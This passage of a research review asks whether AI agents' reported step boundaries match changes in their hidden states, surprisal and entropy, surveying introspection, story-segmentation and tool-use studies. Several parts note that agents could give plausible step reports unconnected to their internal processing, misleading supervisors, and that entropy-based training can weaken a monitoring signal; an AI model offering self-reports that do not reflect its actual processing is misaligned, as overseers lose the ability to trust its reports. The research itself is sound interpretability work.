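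Okcu and colleagues measured a lag, although for choices of action instead of step boundaries. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move around a small grid, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model reasoned in writing before each move. The researchers cut the reasoning off at many points and made the model choose immediately between the four directions. They found the earliest point after which its preferred direction never changed.

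In 753 decisions, the reasoning also contained an explicit commitment to a move. The preference had settled before that statement in all but about one case in a thousand, by a median of 523 tokens. This order is partly expected, since a forced answer will usually agree with a move the text has already named. The length of the gap is more informative, because it means that for roughly half of its reasoning, the model was writing about a choice it would already have made if stopped. But the preference had formed gradually, changing direction six times on average before it settled, so the settling point was not necessarily a sharp break.

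All of this happened within single turns, so an analysis that averaged hidden states over each turn, like the one in the invented repair, would have found no lag. The lag can also depend on what researchers measure. In *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, He, Homan and Hinzen (2026) ran stories through the language model Qwen3-4B and found that some changes in its hidden states peaked at the last word of a sentence, while surprisal and the distance between successive hidden states peaked just after it. *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain* also found different lags in different brain regions.

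### Other reasons for a match

Reported and internal boundaries may match far more often than chance for reasons that have little to do with steps. An agent that announces a new step usually starts a new sentence, and often a new paragraph or list item. A study by He and colleagues found that hidden states around the last word of a sentence varied in more independent directions than usual, and the path from one hidden state to the next became straighter. The researchers tried to explain these changes using the difficulty of the grammar and how well each word fitted the words before it. The explanation improved considerably when they also included whether the word ended a sentence. Including this helped much less in explaining surprisal, which measures how unexpected each word is.

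This result comes from one small model reading English stories, but it is enough to show that researchers should compare reported boundaries with places that have the same formatting but no new step, such as an ordinary paragraph break in the agent's reasoning. Comparing them with random words would mostly measure the effect of punctuation.

New steps also tend to bring new subject matter. When the agent in the example turns from time zones to the code that saves bookings, its vocabulary changes, so its hidden states would change even if it had no representation of steps. Oetringer and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in recordings of 15 people watching *Forrest Gump*. Before comparing brain changes with event boundaries, they removed any brain activity they could predict from camera cuts, changes of location, speech, sound and visual features. The remaining matches were in areas such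 as the angular gyrus and prefrontal cortex, but not in early visual areas. Without this correction, the vast majority of the cortex seemed to match the event boundaries.

The same correction for an agent would use changes in vocabulary, open file and tool. But it could remove too much. If an agent nearly always opens a new file when it changes its explanation for a fault, removing the effect of new files will also remove part of the effect of new explanations. Cases where one changes without the other are more useful, such as when an agent adopts a new explanation while reading the same file.

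Tool results cause a related problem. When a long error message arrives, surprisal and hidden states may both jump, and the agent may then report a new step because of what the message contains. Researchers can compare results of similar length from the same tool, only some of which led to a reported boundary. They can also look for shifts in the model's reasoning before it calls the tool, when there is no new result to react to.

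Analysts who try many layers and units of text can find a match by chance. In *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should state the unit they analyse, such as a word, separately from the stretch of text over which they combine measurements. They regard tokens as a technical convenience, since a tokeniser can split "don't" into two pieces for reasons unrelated to how people process language. For agents, researchers should choose the layer, the unit and the threshold for counting a change on one set of runs, then test those choices on another.

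The choice of layer may matter less for some kinds of information. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from hidden states, on an agent that handled customer requests for a simulated shop. The probe predicted whether the result of one tool call had supplied information for a later one. They measured its accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is guessing. The probe reached 0.864 at layer 14 and stayed within about 0.02 of that in the deeper layers they tested, up to layer 64. This result does not establish whether shifts between steps are equally easy to find across layers.

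The most difficult confound is that the agent can work out its steps by rereading the transcript. To estimate how well this would work, researchers can delete the announcements from the transcript and ask an observer with no access to the hidden states to predict the reported boundaries. Sun and Kazakov built baselines of this kind. One that used the order of the calls scored 0.792, and one that added tool names and overlapping text scored 0.830, compared with 0.869 for the probe. A few simple features of the text were therefore enough to achieve most of the probe's performance.

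Even if the agent's reports matched its internal boundaries much better than the observer's did, that would not show that the reports depend on its internal state. A language model computes its hidden states from the text so far, so anyone with a copy of the model and the full transcript could recompute them. In an ordinary run, hidden states can make information easier to find, but they can't contain anything that the text and the model's weights don't determine. To test for that dependence, researchers have to change the internal state while keeping the text the same.

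### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could run an open-weight agent (one whose internals anyone can inspect) on several hundred long tasks and save its token probabilities, hidden states and tool calls. In half the runs, they would instruct it to declare each new step. In the other half, they would omit this instruction and could adapt the method of Okcu and colleagues to find where the agent would place its boundaries. At every gap, they would copy the run, ask the copy whether a new step has begun, record the probability of "yes" and discard the copy. The answer would never enter the original transcript, so it could not affect later hidden states.

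The researchers would next train two classifiers to predict the reports in runs that neither had seen. One would get only the text (including its formatting), the tool results and an observer's guesses. The other would also get the uncertainty and hidden-state measures. The second classifier would have to do better for there to be any sign of internal information that the observer had missed.

The last stage would be an intervention. In the invented repair example, researchers could leave the transcript up to turn 9 unchanged, edit the hidden states so that the change at gap 7 came at gap 5 instead, and ask the model where its latest step began. The transcript would have to contain no announcement of a new step, or the model could simply point to it.

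Two recent experiments on introspection use a simpler form of this design. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), a model reads nine numbered sentences, the researchers disturb its internal activity at one of them, and the model has to say which. The researchers also use a probe to identify the sentence from the model's activity, which shows whether the information was available when the model answered. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses ten positions in the text and sometimes makes no change, so "none" can be the right answer.

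Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, describes stricter controls. Sham runs, in which nothing changes, expose a model that always claims to notice something. Random edits, chosen to disrupt the output as much as the real edit does, test whether the model is only reacting to general disruption. Matching the disruption is harder than matching the size of the edit, and Ferrara fully achieved it for one of eight models. A model trained to report such edits checks the method, because if even that model fails, the other models' failures don't show that they can't notice the edits.

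An edit could move the reported step boundary simply by making the model misread the transcript, for example by treating a passed test as a failure. As a further control, the researchers should ask the edited model factual questions about the transcript and keep only edits that leave the answers unchanged.

Three explanations for a match make different predictions:

| Test | The agent bases its report on its internal state | The agent bases its report on the transcript | Writing the report causes the shift |
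|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Shift comes before the report | Shift and report both follow visible cues, in any order | Shift comes with the report or after it |
| Runs without declarations | Shifts remain | Shifts remain where the text changes | Shifts disappear |
| Internal measures added to the text | Prediction improves | No gain over a strong observer | No gain before the announcement |
| Internal shift moved, text unchanged | Report moves | Report stays | Report stays |
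| Announcement inserted at a random gap | No more effect than a neutral sentence | No more effect than a neutral sentence | New shift appears |

More than one explanation could be true at once. An agent might notice a failed test in the transcript, change direction internally and then strengthen the change by announcing it. Okcu and colleagues found something like this strengthening effect in the grid experiment. When they added a sentence supporting the move the model currently preferred, the average probability of that move rose from 0.757 to 0.989.

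No study appears to have run this experiment on step boundaries. The closest is the grid experiment, because it tracked the model's preferences, its answers to questions about the grid, and its hidden states, and then intervened on both the text and the hidden states. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, the model gave the move that matched the new reasoning a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67, and the original move 0.13 to 0.17. But adding a direction associated with a chosen move to the hidden states produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, as often as adding a random direction did. Replacing the complete hidden states of the last 12 reasoning tokens at one layer worked in at most 20.8% of cases.

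Sun and Kazakov similarly found that replacing hidden states at one tool call with those from another run changed their probe's reading at a later call, but not the agent's choice of tool. Okcu and colleagues point out that when such edits don't change behavior, the model may still use the information, since the edits may have targeted the wrong layers or directions. If a reported step boundary did not move after an edit, the same doubt would apply unless the researchers could show that the edit had changed something else the agent did.

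## Do language models divide stories where people do?

Language models can divide a written story at many of the places where people do, without special training. Most of the evidence comes from psychologists who wanted a cheaper way to mark event boundaries in long stories. Their experiments test whether a model can predict where people usually put boundaries, an ability an agent could use to write a believable list of its own steps.

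### GPT-3 and three stories

Michelmann and colleagues first reported the finding in 2023. They told GPT-3 that an event is "an ongoing coherent situation" and asked it to copy a story word for word, starting a new line whenever one event ended and another began. The prompt contained no examples. The model dates from 2022 and is several generations old.

The stories were a short tale told on stage, a half-hour podcast and a science-fiction radio play. People listened to the recordings and pressed a key at each boundary. The tale had 205 listeners, the podcast had 138 (each marked only a quarter of it) and the play had 10. To find the consensus boundaries, the researchers calculated the share of listeners who had pressed the key around each moment, smoothed those values and took the peaks above a threshold. They then moved each peak to the nearest sentence break and compared these boundaries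 with GPT-3's line breaks using Hamming distance, where a lower score means closer agreement.

| Story | Listeners' events | GPT-3's events | Distance | GPT-3's "long" events | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage tale, first hearing | 19 | 23 | 0.255 | 14 | 0.223 |
| Stage tale, second hearing | 20 | 23 | 0.245 | 14 | 0.191 |
| Podcast | 43 | 88 | 0.250 | 59 | 0.193 |
| Radio play | 30 | 139 | 0.264 | 76 | 0.168 |

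GPT-3 matched the consensus better than chance in all three stories, though only narrowly for the podcast (p = 0.044). It also marked too many events, especially in the radio play. Asking for "long" events cut the number by a third to a half, so the wording of the request affected event size, as it does with people.

The best-known claim from this study is that GPT-3 came closer to the consensus than the average person did. On the first hearing of the stage tale, GPT-3's average distance from the consensus over repeated runs was 0.261, compared with 0.281 for the average listener. For the podcast, the figures were 0.249 and 0.302. On the second hearing of the tale, the difference was too small to distinguish from noise.

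That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because marking few breaks tends to produce a low Hamming distance. The published figures for the first hearing fit a text with 94 sentence breaks, of which GPT-3 marked 22 and the consensus 18, with 8 in common. About 4 would match by chance, so the overlap is greater than chance would predict. But a blank list would differ from the consensus at only 18 breaks, giving a distance of 0.19, lower than that of either GPT-3 or the average listener. In the radio play, a blank list would score about 0.07 or less. Individual listeners marked between 3 and 86 breaks in the tale, and those who marked the most raised the average human distance.

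Michelmann and colleagues also recorded the probability that GPT-3 gave to a line break as it copied each story. For the stage tale, this probability correlated with the share of listeners pressing the key (0.31 and 0.36 for the two hearings). For the podcast, the correlation was only 0.09.

The people and the model also had different information. Listeners heard pauses and changes of tone, and on a first hearing they had to mark boundaries without knowing what came next. GPT-3 had only a transcript, but it could use later text when placing each boundary.

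### People who agreed more with the model than with each other

In *Event segmentation applications in large language model enabled automated recall assessments*, Panela, Barnett and colleagues (2025) made the comparison fairer by giving people and models the same written text. Twenty people read three passages of about 1,500 words from Trevor Noah's memoir *Born a Crime*, printed without paragraph breaks, and drew a line wherever one large event ended and another began. GPT-4 and LLaMA 3.0, a model from Meta that anyone can download, received almost the same prompt as GPT-3. Each model divided every passage 20 times at each of three temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is).

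At the two lower temperatures, GPT-4 marked about as many events as the readers did. Individual readers' marks also correlated better with the average of GPT-4's runs than with the average of the other readers. LLaMA marked more events than the readers did at every temperature and did not show this advantage.

Averaging explains part of the result. Suppose any two readers' marks correlate at ρ because they share a sense of how the story divides, and everything else in their marks is individual. A model that reproduced only the shared part would correlate with each reader at √ρ, which is higher than ρ. If ρ is 0.25, for example, the model would correlate with each reader at 0.5. A person can therefore agree more with the model than with another person, even if the model captures nothing beyond what readers share.

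Panela and colleagues set a higher bar, since they compared each reader with the average of 19 others, which has already lost much of its individual noise:

correlation with the average of n other readers = ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ at 0.25 and n at 19, this comes to 0.46. To exceed 0.46, the model's marks would have to correlate with the shared pattern at about 0.93. If GPT-4 had this advantage, it was very good at finding typical boundaries. But Panela and colleagues inferred the advantage by comparing averages and did not report a direct test of the difference.

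They did test a related measure. They repeatedly split the readers into two groups of ten and compared one group's boundaries with the other's, then with those from ten GPT-4 runs. GPT-4's boundaries matched the first group's better than the other readers' did at the two lower temperatures, but worse at the highest. LLaMA's always matched worse than the other readers' did.

This test favors groups whose members mark the same places. A place counted as a boundary if even one group member marked it, and the score was the share of the shorter list of boundaries that also appeared in the longer one. Ten nearly identical GPT-4 runs produce a short list of popular places, each of which at least one of ten readers probably marked, whereas ten people produce many boundaries that nobody else chose. The researchers also counted 100 random splits of the same 20 readers as separate observations, so their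 very small p-values overstate the certainty.

Eleven other people then judged marks on the printed passages, without knowing that some were GPT-4's boundaries and others were roughly the middles of its events. They confidently accepted GPT-4's boundaries, but their average rating for the middles was almost zero on a scale from −1 (certainly not a boundary) to 1 (certainly a boundary). People did not reliably reject misplaced marks, so an agent's list of steps could seem sensible to a supervisor even if some of its boundaries were wrong.

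The boundaries were also useful for measuring memory. GPT-4 divided each passage and each reader's spoken recollection of it into events, and other models turned the events into vectors that represent their meaning. Each event in the passage was scored by its correlation with the most similar event in the recollection. These scores correlated with human ratings at 0.52 to 0.64, depending on which model made the vectors. However, the test did not compare GPT-4's events with events of other sizes or with arbitrary divisions.

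### Newer models and other material

No study appears to have repeated these comparisons between people and models on stories with the leading models of 2026. *Can an LVLM Perceive Event Boundaries Like a Human?* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, on video clips of about ten seconds. On its own, Gemini placed marks that matched human ones 85% of the time, but it found only 55% of the human boundaries. GPT-3 had the opposite problem with stories. A simple method that looked for changes between video frames found 75% of the human boundaries. When Gemini could revise that method's list, the share rose to 81%, and 69% of the marks matched human ones.

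Gemini was more convincing when judging boundaries that something else had proposed. Kang and colleagues showed Gemini and ten people the same 100 candidates from long videos recorded with wearable cameras. Gemini ranked sixth among the eleven judges for agreement with the majority. It agreed with the majority in 70% of cases where people were not evenly split, and in 87% of the 23 cases where all ten people agreed. However, an agent that lists its own steps has to find every boundary, which is a different skill from recognising one that has been proposed.

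Texts with no familiar division into episodes would better test whether models have merely learned where existing texts are divided. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) uses three Sumerian myths for this reason. Shvets had Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max divide each myth ten times and label every segment with one of seven functions, such as "contact" or "disruption". One human expert, who had designed the labels, did the same task three times over several months. The study compared each reader's divisions only with that reader's own earlier ones, so it doesn't show whether the models agreed with the expert.

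The expert put boundaries in similar places each time but often changed the labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the expert's consistency ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 for boundaries and from 0.17 to 0.29 for labels. The models' labels were much more consistent, at 0.50 to 0.85. Opus also tended to use a similar order of functions in all three myths, so its order in two of them helped predict its order in the third. This was much less true of the expert. This is only a case study, with one expert whose runs were months apart, unlike the models' runs. The results still give a reason for caution about agents, because a model that applies a standard template will give consistent answers even when the template doesn't fit.

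Asking a model to copy out a text as it divides it can also cause errors. Michelmann and colleagues used only half of GPT-3's text window because longer copies sometimes drifted from the original. *Topic Segmentation Using Generative Language Models* (2026) avoids copying by numbering the sentences and asking the model for the numbers where new segments begin. Researchers could similarly ask agents for turn numbers, so that a copying error does not look like a misplaced step boundary.

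### From someone else's story to an agent's own work

These results concern what models write when asked to find boundaries. In a short workshop paper, *Attention Redistribution During Event Segmentation In Large Language Model*, Xu and Yang (2024) looked inside a model by studying its attention, the mechanism through which it draws information from other words in the text. When the model divided stories, its attention moved towards words that indicate possible changes in time, place, objects or goals, and away from other words.

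This suggests that the model uses sensible cues, but it had already been instructed to find boundaries. An instruction to find every colour in a story would presumably increase attention to colour words, but that wouldn't show that the model organises stories by colour. The change in attention also doesn't prove that the boundaries depend on the words that receive more of it. Researchers would have to block attention to those words and see whether the boundaries move.

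When a model adds a line break, its hidden states must differ in some way, because they produce its output. But the model may compute that difference only because it was asked to mark boundaries. A person can mark every change of weather in a novel without having divided the plot that way while reading. To learn whether a model's processing is divided into events, researchers have to record that processing while the model reads or works without being told to look for boundaries.

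Models can also learn where people put boundaries from the paragraph breaks, scene breaks and chapters in their training text. Writers often place these where the time, setting or subject changes. GPT-3's task was to put line breaks into prose, which is close to restoring paragraphs. GPT-4's training text may even have included the published memoir with its original paragraphs. A model could do well at this task by learning where writers start new lines, even if its own processing has no matching divisions.

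The same knowledge would also help divide an agent's transcript into steps. In the invented repair, a reader could identify both reported steps from the search for time-zone code and the discovery of the wrong day count, even with the announcements deleted. An agent could therefore report believable boundaries whether its hidden states had changed at gaps 2 and 7 or nowhere.

A fair test should focus on places where outside readers disagree about whether a new step has begun, because knowing where boundaries usually fall helps less there. If an agent's reports still matched its internal shifts in those places, and other models' guesses did not, that would be better evidence that the reports contain information that outside readers missed.

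## Do prediction errors rise where a new step begins?

When people listen to stories, they tend to mark a new event where a language model's predictions change sharply. Words to which the model assigned low probability are a much poorer guide to where people mark events. It is still unknown whether anything similar happens at an agent's reported steps. Several studies have measured how uncertain agents are after they receive tool results, but none compared this with where the agents said their steps began. These studies also measured uncertainty about the agent's own next words, which is different from an error about the world.

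### Three ways to measure surprise

The surprisal of a token xₜ is −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where x₁ to xₜ₋₁ are the preceding tokens. *Executive resources shape the impact of language predictability across the adult lifespan* describes entropy as the average surprisal of all possible continuations.

Bayesian surprise compares what the model predicted before a token arrived with what it predicts afterwards:

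Bayesian surprise(t) = Σ q(z) log (q(z) / p(z)), summed over every possible outcome z

Here p(z) is the earlier probability of an outcome and q(z) is the later one. This quantity is also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the token doesn't change the probabilities.

The invented repair shows how the measures differ. Suppose that in turn 11, before the test result comes back, the agent thinks the test is as likely to pass as to fail. It therefore gives a probability of 0.5 to writing its closing message next and 0.5 to looking for another cause. When the word "passed" arrives, these change to 0.9 and 0.1. The Bayesian surprise is

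0.9 log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

The word "passed" had a probability of 1/2, so its surprisal is 1 bit. Suppose the test output also contains a random eight-character code drawn from the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. If each character is one token, it has a probability of 1/16 and a surprisal of 4 bits. The whole code has a surprisal of 32 bits, yet it makes no difference to what the agent does next. A search for the highest surprisal would pick out the code and miss the test result.

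Entropy can also stay the same when the agent changes direction. If the two probabilities went from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the agent would have reversed its plans, but the entropy would be 0.47 bits both before and after. The Bayesian surprise would be about 2.5 bits.

Surprisal does limit how much a token can change the model's predictions about what comes later. The earlier prediction p(z) averages over every possible next token, including the one that arrived, so p(z) is at least p(xₜ) × q(z). The ratio q(z)/p(z) therefore can't exceed 1/p(xₜ), and the Bayesian surprise can't exceed the token's surprisal. A token that the model was certain to see doesn't change its later predictions, while an improbable one may change them a lot or, like the random code, not at all.

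That limit applies only when both predictions are about the same outcome. The model's predictions for the next word and the word after that are easier to compare, because the model produces both anyway, but they concern different positions in the text. After "New", a model might strongly predict "York", and after "York" it might predict "City" or a comma. The two distributions are very different even though a reader learns almost nothing from seeing "York".

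The choice of which predictions to compare also matters for planned steps. When an agent finishes one checklist item and starts the next, its predictions may shift from editing code to reading it. Successive predictions would then differ greatly, but predictions about the same future action would barely change, because the action was already in the agent's plan.

### What listeners' boundaries follow

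Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Event Segmentation In Story Listening Using Deep Language Models*, used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to calculate the probability of every possible next word at each point in three stories. From these probabilities they calculated surprisal, entropy and a Kullback-Leibler divergence, then used regression to relate the three measures to the event boundaries that listeners marked in the same stories. In the preliminary results, boundaries were associated with brief increases in the divergence. The journal article, *Bayesian Surprise Predicts Human Event Segmentation in Story Listening* (2023), reports the same association for Bayesian surprise and none for surprisal.

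High prediction error may not coincide with the start of a new step. In "she handed him a marmalade sandwich", the word "marmalade" is hard to predict, but the scene continues as before. "The next morning" consists of ordinary words, yet after it the reader must expect a different time and perhaps a different place and different people. A measure of improbable words would mark "marmalade" rather than the change of scene.

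Kumar and colleagues take the result as support for event segmentation theory, in which a rise in prediction error causes people to start a new event. How strongly it supports the theory depends on which predictions they compared, and the abstracts of the two papers don't specify this. If they compared predictions about the same later words, a high value means that the listener has learned something new. If they compared successive next-word predictions, even a completely expected change of scene could give a high value. The finding would then fit the view of Shim and colleagues, who argue that people start a new event when earlier information stops mattering, whether or not anything surprised them.

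Successive predictions also change at the ends of sentences, where listeners often mark boundaries. A fair test therefore compares the boundaries listeners marked with sentence endings they didn't mark.

Boundaries may be related to prediction uncertainty as well as prediction error. *Predictions Shape Event-Based Episodic Memory Organization* also compared a language model's next-word predictions with boundaries that people marked in spoken stories. The boundaries were associated with both error and uncertainty, online and in person. This agrees with the film studies by Nguyen and colleagues.

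In a further experiment, people remembered events better, and connected them more with what followed, when the boundary came at a moment of high error. When it came at a moment of high uncertainty, their memories of the event were less connected to the rest. An agent's checklist would not distinguish these two kinds of boundary, since a step that began because a test failed unexpectedly looks the same on the list as one that began because the agent had run out of ideas.

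All these measures work word by word, but an event or a tool result can be hundreds of words long. *Surprising narrative events elicit convergent responses* (Zhang, 2025) measured surprise over longer stretches. The researchers had a language model generate a continuation of the story, then converted both this and the real continuation into embeddings, which here are lists of 4,096 numbers that represent meaning. They calculated how different the two were and averaged the result within each event. They also collected ratings from two groups of 30 listeners, who moved a slider whenever their surprise changed.

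This method gives a model credit for predicting the right content in different words. It would suit tool results, since a researcher could have the agent's model write the result it expects and compare that with the real one. However, Zhang used it to measure how surprising whole events were, not to find where they began.

### When an agent can be wrong

Unlike a listener, an agent writes much of its own text. Suppose its next message is equally likely to begin with "The", "I", "Now" or "Next". The entropy is 2 bits, and whichever word the software picks will have a surprisal of 2 bits, even though it doesn't contradict the model's prediction. In text the agent writes, surprisal equals entropy on average, so a jump in surprisal mostly reflects the model's uncertainty about what to write.

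The equality holds only if researchers measure surprisal and entropy with the probabilities the software used to pick the word. Software often lowers the temperature before sampling, which shifts probability toward the words the model already rates as likelier. If a model gives two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.6 changes them to about 0.91 and 0.09, and the entropy drops from 0.72 bits to 0.44. The entropy formula in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* includes this adjustment. Values from studies with different settings are therefore hard to compare.

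Uncertainty about wording is also different from uncertainty about actions. Suppose a researcher restarts an agent 20 times from the same point, and 19 of the copies open the same file, each after announcing the action in different words. The entropy of the wording is high, but the entropy of the choice of action is only about 0.29 bits. An agent's wording could therefore be hard to predict at the start of a new step even when the agent has little doubt about what to do.

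An agent can make a prediction error about the world only when something arrives from outside, such as a tool result or a message from the user. The agent doesn't have to state a prediction first, because researchers can run the model over the tool result and record the probability it gave to each token. The total prediction error will be high for any long result full of file names and timestamps, and an average over hundreds of tokens could hide a large error on the one word that mattered.

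A better measure would be the change in what the agent is about to do. Researchers could copy the run just before and just after the tool result arrives, make each copy choose its next action, and calculate the Bayesian surprise between the two copies' action probabilities. Okcu and colleagues forced choices this way to track an agent's preferences through its reasoning. The first copy would need to predict what it will do after seeing the result, so researchers would have to word that question carefully.

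Unlike film viewers, agents can also act to reduce their uncertainty, as infants can to a degree. *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain* describes earlier work by Gumbsch and colleagues, in which a computer model that directs its gaze according to its uncertainty successfully predicted where infants look. An agent that is unsure which part of a program is at fault can search the code. Its uncertainty would then be highest before the tool call, and any prediction error would come after it. The agent could announce a new step either before or after the call.

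### What happens to entropy after a tool result

The pilot experiment in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* found that entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after a tool call. It used two kinds of agent, one that answered knowledge questions with a search engine and one that solved computational problems with Python. Entropy also tended to rise early in the agents' reasoning, before any tool call, but less than it did after tool results. The larger rise after tool results is therefore less likely to be just the ordinary uncertainty of starting a piece of work.

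The researchers suggest that text from outside disrupts the model's reasoning because it differs from what the model writes itself. They attribute the larger rise after searches to the fact that searches return informative prose, while Python mostly returns numbers. But the two agents worked on different kinds of problems, so the difference might come from the problems rather than the tools. Giving one agent both tools for the same problems could separate these explanations.

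They then used the rise to train agents. After each tool result, the model writes a few tokens, and the training software compares their entropy with that of the first tokens of the run:

P = α + β × ΔH

where ΔH is the change in entropy, and α and β are fixed settings. If P is above a threshold, the software splits the run at that point and tries several continuations. Agents trained this way did better across 13 benchmarks than agents trained with methods that sample only whole runs, while making half as many tool calls during training. The method also changed how the software assigned credit for success, so the splitting may not deserve all of it. Still, the result suggests that the agent's choices after an uncertain tool result often affect how the run turns out. An agent can face such a choice in the middle of a step, however, such as which of two files to open first.

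*Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* measured entropy over longer stretches. It averaged entropy over all the reasoning between one tool call and the next, then calculated the change across each call:

ΔHₖ = H(rₖ) − H(rₖ₋₁)

where rₖ₋₁ is the reasoning just before call k and rₖ is the reasoning just after its result. A separate language model judged whether each call was good or poor. The table gives the average change for two small models, each with 8 billion parameters.

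| Model and quality of call | Mathematics | Search | Deep search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, good calls | −0.037 | −0.014 | −0.023 |
| Qwen3, poor calls | +0.018 | +0.038 | +0.003 |
| Llama 3.1, good calls | −0.041 | +0.001 | −0.030 |
| Llama 3.1, poor calls | −0.001 | +0.033 | +0.002 |

Entropy mostly fell after good calls and rose after poor ones. The researchers describe the fall after good calls as consistent, but entropy rose very slightly after Llama's good search calls. All the changes are small. For comparison, a fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 or 1, depending on the logarithm used.

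The two studies measured entropy over different lengths of text, which may explain why one found a rise after a tool call and the other found a drop. An agent could be very unsure in its first 50 tokens after a result and then become surer than it was before the call. A boundary detector would then find a jump in entropy if it looked only at the first few tokens, but a drop if it averaged over the whole passage. This explanation is a guess, because neither study reports both measures for the same calls.

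*AlphaDiana* partly supports this. For two open models, the researchers plotted average entropy against the number of tokens since the last tool result. Entropy often fell as the model kept writing, both in runs that ended in correct answers and in runs that ended in wrong ones. Some long failed runs had low average entropy, both under the OpenCode harness and when the model answered in a single response without tools. Falling entropy therefore means the model has become more certain, possibly about something false.

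*AlphaDiana* calculates entropy from only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, rescaled to add up to 1, because the rest were not available. If a record keeps just the top two candidates, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and the other 0.6 is spread evenly over 1,024 tokens, the full entropy is about 7.3 bits, but the rescaled pair gives 0.8. Real records keep more candidates, so the error is usually smaller, but it is largest where the model is most uncertain. The method could therefore understate a peak in entropy right after a tool result. Entropy patterns also vary with the harness, so a rule tuned on one harness may not work on another.

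None of this shows that entropy rises specifically at reported boundaries. In the invented repair, all 11 gaps follow a tool result, but the agent reports a new step at only two of them. To link the rise to reported steps, a study would have to show that entropy rises more at those two gaps than at the nine where the agent continued the same step.

Even then, a missing peak would be hard to interpret, because the agent might have chosen its new direction earlier, as the agent in the grid experiment usually did, and have little uncertainty left when it announces the change. Studies of written reasoning are a better test because they measure entropy where no tool result interrupts the text.

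Training could also weaken entropy as an independent check. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* rewards agents for lowering it. In one version, the reward is the score for the final answer multiplied by the share of tool calls after which entropy fell. These agents made far fewer tool calls with similar accuracy. But this training favors lower entropy after every tool result, even one that resolved nothing, so a supervisor would learn less from a drop in entropy.

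### Cutting a text where surprisal is high

*Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs* (Fountas, Benfeghoul and colleagues, 2024) introduces EM-LLM, which uses surprisal to divide text into episodes, to help models work with texts too long to process at once. The system keeps recent text in full, stores older text as separate episodes, and retrieves the episodes most relevant to what the model is processing. It can also retrieve the episodes next to them, because people who recall one event often then recall the events around it.

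A token can start a new episode if

−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) > μ + γσ

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of surprisal over a window of recent tokens, and γ sets how strict the rule is. If recent tokens had an average surprisal of 3 bits with a standard deviation of 2, and γ is 1, the threshold is 5 bits. Any token with a probability below 1/32 would then start an episode. With γ at 2, the probability would have to be below 1/128.

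Fountas and colleagues call this quantity Bayesian surprise, but the formula is for surprisal, which did not predict listeners' boundaries in Kumar and colleagues' study. After the rule sets the initial boundaries, EM-LLM can move each one to make the tokens within an episode more similar to one another and less similar to those outside it. It measures similarity using the vectors that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. With this adjustment, the final boundaries depend on the model's internal representations as well as its predictions.

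The researchers found that methods based on surprisal matched the human boundaries that Kumar and colleagues had collected more closely than methods that cut the text into equal pieces did. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the comparison could not show whether the researchers' own rule marked too many boundaries. Listeners' marks form a curve with higher and lower peaks, and the researchers took the most likely positions on it as the human boundaries, choosing as many as their rule had produced.

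They also scored the match with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of boundaries would have to move to become the other. They reasonably preferred it because it allows for uncertainty about where people place a boundary. But they report that more standard measures showed very little difference between the methods.

The strictness setting, γ, also affects where episodes begin. In a separate test on English books, γ was 0.001, which puts the threshold almost exactly at the recent average. Without other limits, this rule could start a new episode every few words. Such short pieces may be useful for storage, but people wouldn't normally call them events.

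As a memory system, EM-LLM did somewhat better than an earlier one that cut text into fixed-size pieces. With the model Mistral 7B, the average score on a set of long-text tasks rose from 41.9 to 43.7, and much of the gain came from a task that required finding a particular passage. With Llama 3, the average score rose only from 47.0 to 47.2, and it fell on a second set of tasks. Cutting at surprising tokens can help a model find information again, but these small gains don't show that the cuts divide a text into meaningful events.

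The rule would probably misplace boundaries in an agent's transcript. It would start new episodes at random codes and file names, and the moving window would make it miss real boundaries after a long error log. If the log raised the average surprisal to 6 bits and the standard deviation to 3, the threshold with γ at 1 would be 9 bits, and the sentence in which the agent changed its explanation might not contain a token above it. Measuring the tool results and the agent's own text separately would help, since high surprisal means something different in each.

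A memory system can borrow the idea of events from psychology without measuring prediction errors. Its designer could give a language model the latest messages and ask whether a new episode has begun. This would avoid cuts at random codes, and the last section's evidence suggests that many of the boundaries would look sensible to people. But if the designer cited event segmentation theory, the theory would explain only why the memory has episodes. The boundaries would come from a model's judgement of a transcript, like an agent's reported steps, and the system wouldn't measure whether a prediction had failed. Comparing an agent's reported steps with these episodes would therefore mean comparing two reports.

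## Do a model's hidden states shift at boundaries?

Researchers have found that models' hidden states shift at the ends of sentences, between the events of a story, and when a model listing animals moves on to a different kind of animal. They took these boundaries from punctuation, a list of categories or another model, and did not ask the model under study to report them. For agents, researchers have so far compared hidden states only between turns, which is too coarse to show where a step begins.

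### Distance and direction

The simplest measure of change is the distance between successive hidden states at one layer, which *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* uses to track a response as the model writes it:

distance(t) = ‖h(t) − h(t−1)‖

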